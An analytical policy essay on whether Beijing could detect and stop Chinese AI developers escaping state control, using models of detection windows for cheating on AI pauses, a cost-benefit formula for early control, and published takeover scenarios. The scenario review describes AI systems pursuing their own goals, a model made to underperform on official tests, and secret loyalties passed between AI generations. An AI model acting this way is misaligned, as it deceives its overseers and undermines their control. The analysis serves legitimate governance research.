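Two economic models from 2026 deal with how long one side can cheat unnoticed before the other side's response comes too late. One is about countries and the other about companies, so neither describes a government trying to control a company on its own territory.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines that two countries agree to pause frontier AI development while one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. At the start of the pause, overtaking the leader takes the follower 12 months, twice its original lag, because it has been progressing largely by absorbing the leader's ideas and has fewer left to absorb as it catches up.

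Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A secret programme started after a year of compliance would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years only 5.7. The gap in capability stays the same while both comply, so an observer who compared the two countries' models would see nothing wrong. Inspectors who can find any cheating within ten months would be quick enough at the start of the pause, but a year later they might not find it until more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

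Gan then asks how good monitoring must be to deter cheating. A cheating country has the same chance of being caught each month, and if caught, it returns to an ordinary race. Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for racing. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of detection within the window is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

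A party-state that stood to lose its power would want far better odds. Under Gan's formula, to keep the cheat's chance of success at 5%, the average time to a finding must be about a third of the window.

| Time since the pause began | Window | Average time to a finding that just deters cheating | Average time to a finding that keeps success at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 31 months | 4.0 months |
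| 12 months | 8.6 months | 22 months | 2.9 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.9 months |

These figures assume an immediate response. If officials took 119 days to respond, as long as they took to order the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus, less than two months of the final window would remain for detection. The average time to a finding would then have to be under three weeks.

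The window should also shrink for a state facing a company. The more chips a developer buys while obeying a limit on its AI, the faster it could break that limit, so a deadline for inspectors that was short enough one year may be too long the next. The window is also shorter when the two sides have similar resources. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months even at the start. By analogy, Beijing would have less time to act against a developer that owned as many chips as the rivals whose AI the state would rely on.

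Other parts of the model apply less well to a government and a company. In the main example, the agreement can last only until about month 19, after which monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. That limit matters less to Beijing, which can impose monitoring without a company's consent. The window would also shrink more slowly in China if export controls kept developers' computing from doubling every six months. Gan's window closes when one country overtakes another, but a company might have better AI than its government and still be vulnerable to the police.

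Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that would both lose everything in an AI disaster. The disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. The firms can avoid the risk by both developing at speed g. But each sees the other's internal progress only after a lag, so a firm that breaks the pace can run at full speed for that long before its rival responds. The lead it gains is

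lag × (1 − g).

If two sides agree to go at half of top speed and one cheats by going at full speed, a six-month lag before its rival responds gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. A one-month lag gives it about two weeks. The rival can then race too, but no faster than top speed, so the lead lasts.

The length of the lag matters only when the risk of disaster is at an intermediate level, where the firms can keep to the pace only if the lag is below some limit. When the risk is low, they race regardless of the lag, and when it is high enough, they can keep to the pace even with a long lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag.

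A government speed limit would create the same temptation, and a stricter limit would make it stronger. If cheating took six months to detect, a company limited to a fifth of its top speed could gain almost five months of progress by cheating. The state can threaten a company with much worse than a race, including arrests, but the threat deters the company only if it expects the police to still have power over it when they find out.

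One restraint in the model would also be weaker. The two firms hold back because a disaster would ruin both, but a founder who wanted to escape the Party's control would not see that escape as a disaster. The simple formula may also understate the temptation because it assumes a constant top speed, and a few months' head start could be worth far more late in an accelerating takeoff.

### What early control is worth

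Preemptive control costs something every year, mainly through slower research, and pays off only if a lead appears. Let p be the chance that a potentially decisive lead appears in a given year. Let q_late be the chance that the state loses control if it relies on reactive seizure, q_early the same chance with early control in place, and L the loss if control fails. Early control is then worth its yearly cost if

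yearly cost < p × (q_late − q_early) × L.

Nobody has good estimates of any of these, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose p is 2%, seizure alone fails half the time, and losing control would cost 100 trillion yuan, somewhat less than a year of China's economic output. One policy, light monitoring, places specialists inside the main developers. It costs 1 billion yuan a year and cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 45%. Another, heavy control, requires approval for every large training run. It costs 500 billion yuan a year, mostly in lost innovation, and cuts the chance of failure to 20%.

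Light monitoring is then worth 2% × 5% × 100 trillion, or 100 billion yuan a year, which is a hundred times its cost. Heavy control is worth 600 billion yuan a year, which is also more than it costs. The next table changes one estimate at a time without changing each policy's proportional effect on the chance of failure.

| Estimates | Yearly worth of light monitoring (costs 1 billion yuan) | Yearly worth of heavy control (costs 500 billion yuan) | Policies that pay |
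|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 billion | 600 billion | Both |
| Yearly chance of a lead is 1% | 50 billion | 300 billion | Light only |
| Seizure alone fails 30% of the time | 60 billion | 360 billion | Light only |
| Loss is 200 trillion yuan | 200 billion | 1,200 billion | Both |

The case for light monitoring hardly depends on the estimates, because it would be worth its cost even if a lead had only a one in 5,000 chance of appearing each year. Heavy control would be worth its cost only if that chance were at least one in 60. Even in the first row, a government that already had light monitoring would gain little by adding heavy control, since it would pay another 499 billion yuan for 500 billion yuan of extra protection.

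The dispute over timing affects q_late, which includes the chance that reaction time exceeds the window. If takeoff is slow, or officials can halt a company within days of learning about a jump in capability, seizure alone rarely fails and heavy control is hard to justify. If takeoff is fast and hidden, q_late rises and heavy control becomes easier to justify, provided it works. Most current instruments are poor at detecting companies' internal models, so their q_early may be close to q_late.

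The formula uses the same p for every policy, though heavy control might lower p by slowing research. Such control might also drive founders to hide their work or move abroad, which would make q_early higher than planned.

Powell also describes how a state may prefer to fight if defending the status quo forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Beijing could similarly decide to nationalise or close its leading developer instead of paying to supervise it every year. But China has more than a dozen serious developers, and closing one would not stop another from making the same breakthrough.

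### Who moves first in the scenarios

Scenario writers work through a sequence of events that these models leave out. They choose assumptions and reason carefully about what would follow, but a detailed scenario is not evidence that its events are likely.

In AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the Chinese state acts first. By mid-2026, China's leader has begun to nationalise AI research because the country is short of chips and falling behind the United States. The best researchers gradually join a group led by the fictional company DeepCent, and the state sends most new chips to a secure development zone beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies later steal an American model for the project.

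Beijing therefore controls the researchers and computers before the most dangerous capabilities arrive, and DeepCent never has a chance to escape state control. Fear of the company plays no part in the decision. But controlling the developer does not give the Party control of the AI, because the Chinese system has its own goals in both of the scenario's endings.

The date for this centralisation has passed, and nothing like it has happened. In December 2026 China still has many competing developers, and DeepSeek's founder controls almost all of the company's votes. The scenario's explanation could still prove right later. It implies that Beijing would centralise when it felt it was falling dangerously behind, so a Chinese company that took the lead might remove the pressure for early control.

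The group's later forecasts put the full automation of coding several years further off. Gan reports that, in the group's median forecasts, AI then takes nine to 18 months to surpass top human experts in every field. The uncertainty is very wide, with 90th-percentile forecasts for the length of this takeoff ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

The group's Plan A, published in 2026, is a proposal for avoiding a race. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Governments again move first, this time by agreement with each other. The plan works only if each government already has enough control over its companies to enforce the pause.

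Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) includes a scenario in which an AI company acts before the government does. The company's AI fully automates AI research, then replaces its employees and makes years of technological progress in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government finally tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones, neutralises key officials and takes power.

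The government in this story acts late, even though nobody could overlook trillions of dollars and a huge industrial base. It acts out of concern about monopoly, apparently without understanding that the company has become a military threat. Its failure seems to come more from disbelief or reluctance than from surprise. A Chinese government would have another reason to hesitate, because a company building factories and robots on that scale would be meeting many of the government's industrial targets.

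Forethought gives two main reasons why a company might get so far. The first is that its executives can use the best models before anyone else. Once AI does the research, they may no longer need many of the employees who could warn the authorities. They could also instruct a model to perform badly on official tests.

The second reason is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else. A chief executive could order one generation of AI to build this loyalty into the next, and each generation could pass it on until government departments and the armed forces adopted a compromised system. In China, the AI+ programme could speed that adoption.

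In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson compares the advantages that AI companies and political leaders would have in using AI to seize power. A company has exclusive access to its AI by default, whereas political leaders would have to intervene in the company to get it. But a company has to hide its AI's loyalty, which is technically hard. Someone might invent a better test years later, run it on an old copy of the model and expose the plot. Political leaders can demand loyal AI openly and argue that it is legitimate.

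The Cairo Review expects Beijing to move before a company does, but gradually. It lists five developments that could lead to harder measures:

- a company that becomes strategically indispensable while resisting guidance
- a serious safety or political incident
- a war or an acute crisis
- an American breakthrough that leaves China dependent on private companies
- the use of foreign computing beyond Beijing's control

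Even then, it predicts tighter licensing, more officials inside companies and mandatory government access before any formal expropriation. The first trigger, a company becoming indispensable and able to resist, could come too late, because such a company may already be close to a decisive lead.

### Officials who gain access

If Beijing put officials inside a company early, it might only change who could seize power. Unlike a founder with a superhuman model, a senior security official may have a police force, legal authority over the army and a good excuse for asking soldiers to adopt AI that he controls. Once the company had to give that official access to its best model, he would have the founder's technical advantage as well.

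Several of Forethought's scenarios follow this path. In one, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds and restricts the most dangerous capabilities to a small group that includes the president. The president then uses the group's hacking tools to take over the army's robots and dissolves the legislature. The restrictions were meant to prevent misuse, but they gave him an advantage nobody else could match.

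Davidson considers the risk of such a takeover from above very large in China, where the leadership already faces few checks. A small faction might not need much force. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that military coup plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the military that they have already won. Officials with the best AI for hacking and persuasion could create that impression quickly.

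Embedding could then reproduce the original timing problem inside the state. Top leaders would have to notice that some of their own officials were gaining an advantage, while relying on those same officials for warnings. Powell's argument applies here too, since leaders would have reason to purge a faction early if they expected it to become too strong, and a faction that expected a purge would have reason to strike first.

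If the top leader gains control, the party-state can still make the company comply, although the rest of the Party may have lost its last means of restraining him. If a lower-ranking faction gains control and stops obeying, the party-state has lost control of the company, just as it would have if the founder had escaped.

The Party has long experience of preventing its own officials from building independent power. It can rotate them, divide their responsibilities and have separate bodies investigate them. It can also limit what they can do with the AI. An observer with access to tamper-proof records of how a company uses its models can raise an alarm without being able to give those models orders. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities among several independent parties and buying military AI from more than one developer, which would make it harder for a founder or an official to gain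 a monopoly.

These precautions affect the cost comparison. Suppose that giving officials command of the best models under heavy control added 20 percentage points to the chance of losing control. In the first row of the earlier table, the chance of failure would then rise from 20% to 40%, and heavy control would be worth 200 billion yuan a year, below its cost of 500 billion. If observers who could only read records added one percentage point to that chance, light monitoring would still be worth 80 billion yuan, compared with its cost of 1 billion.
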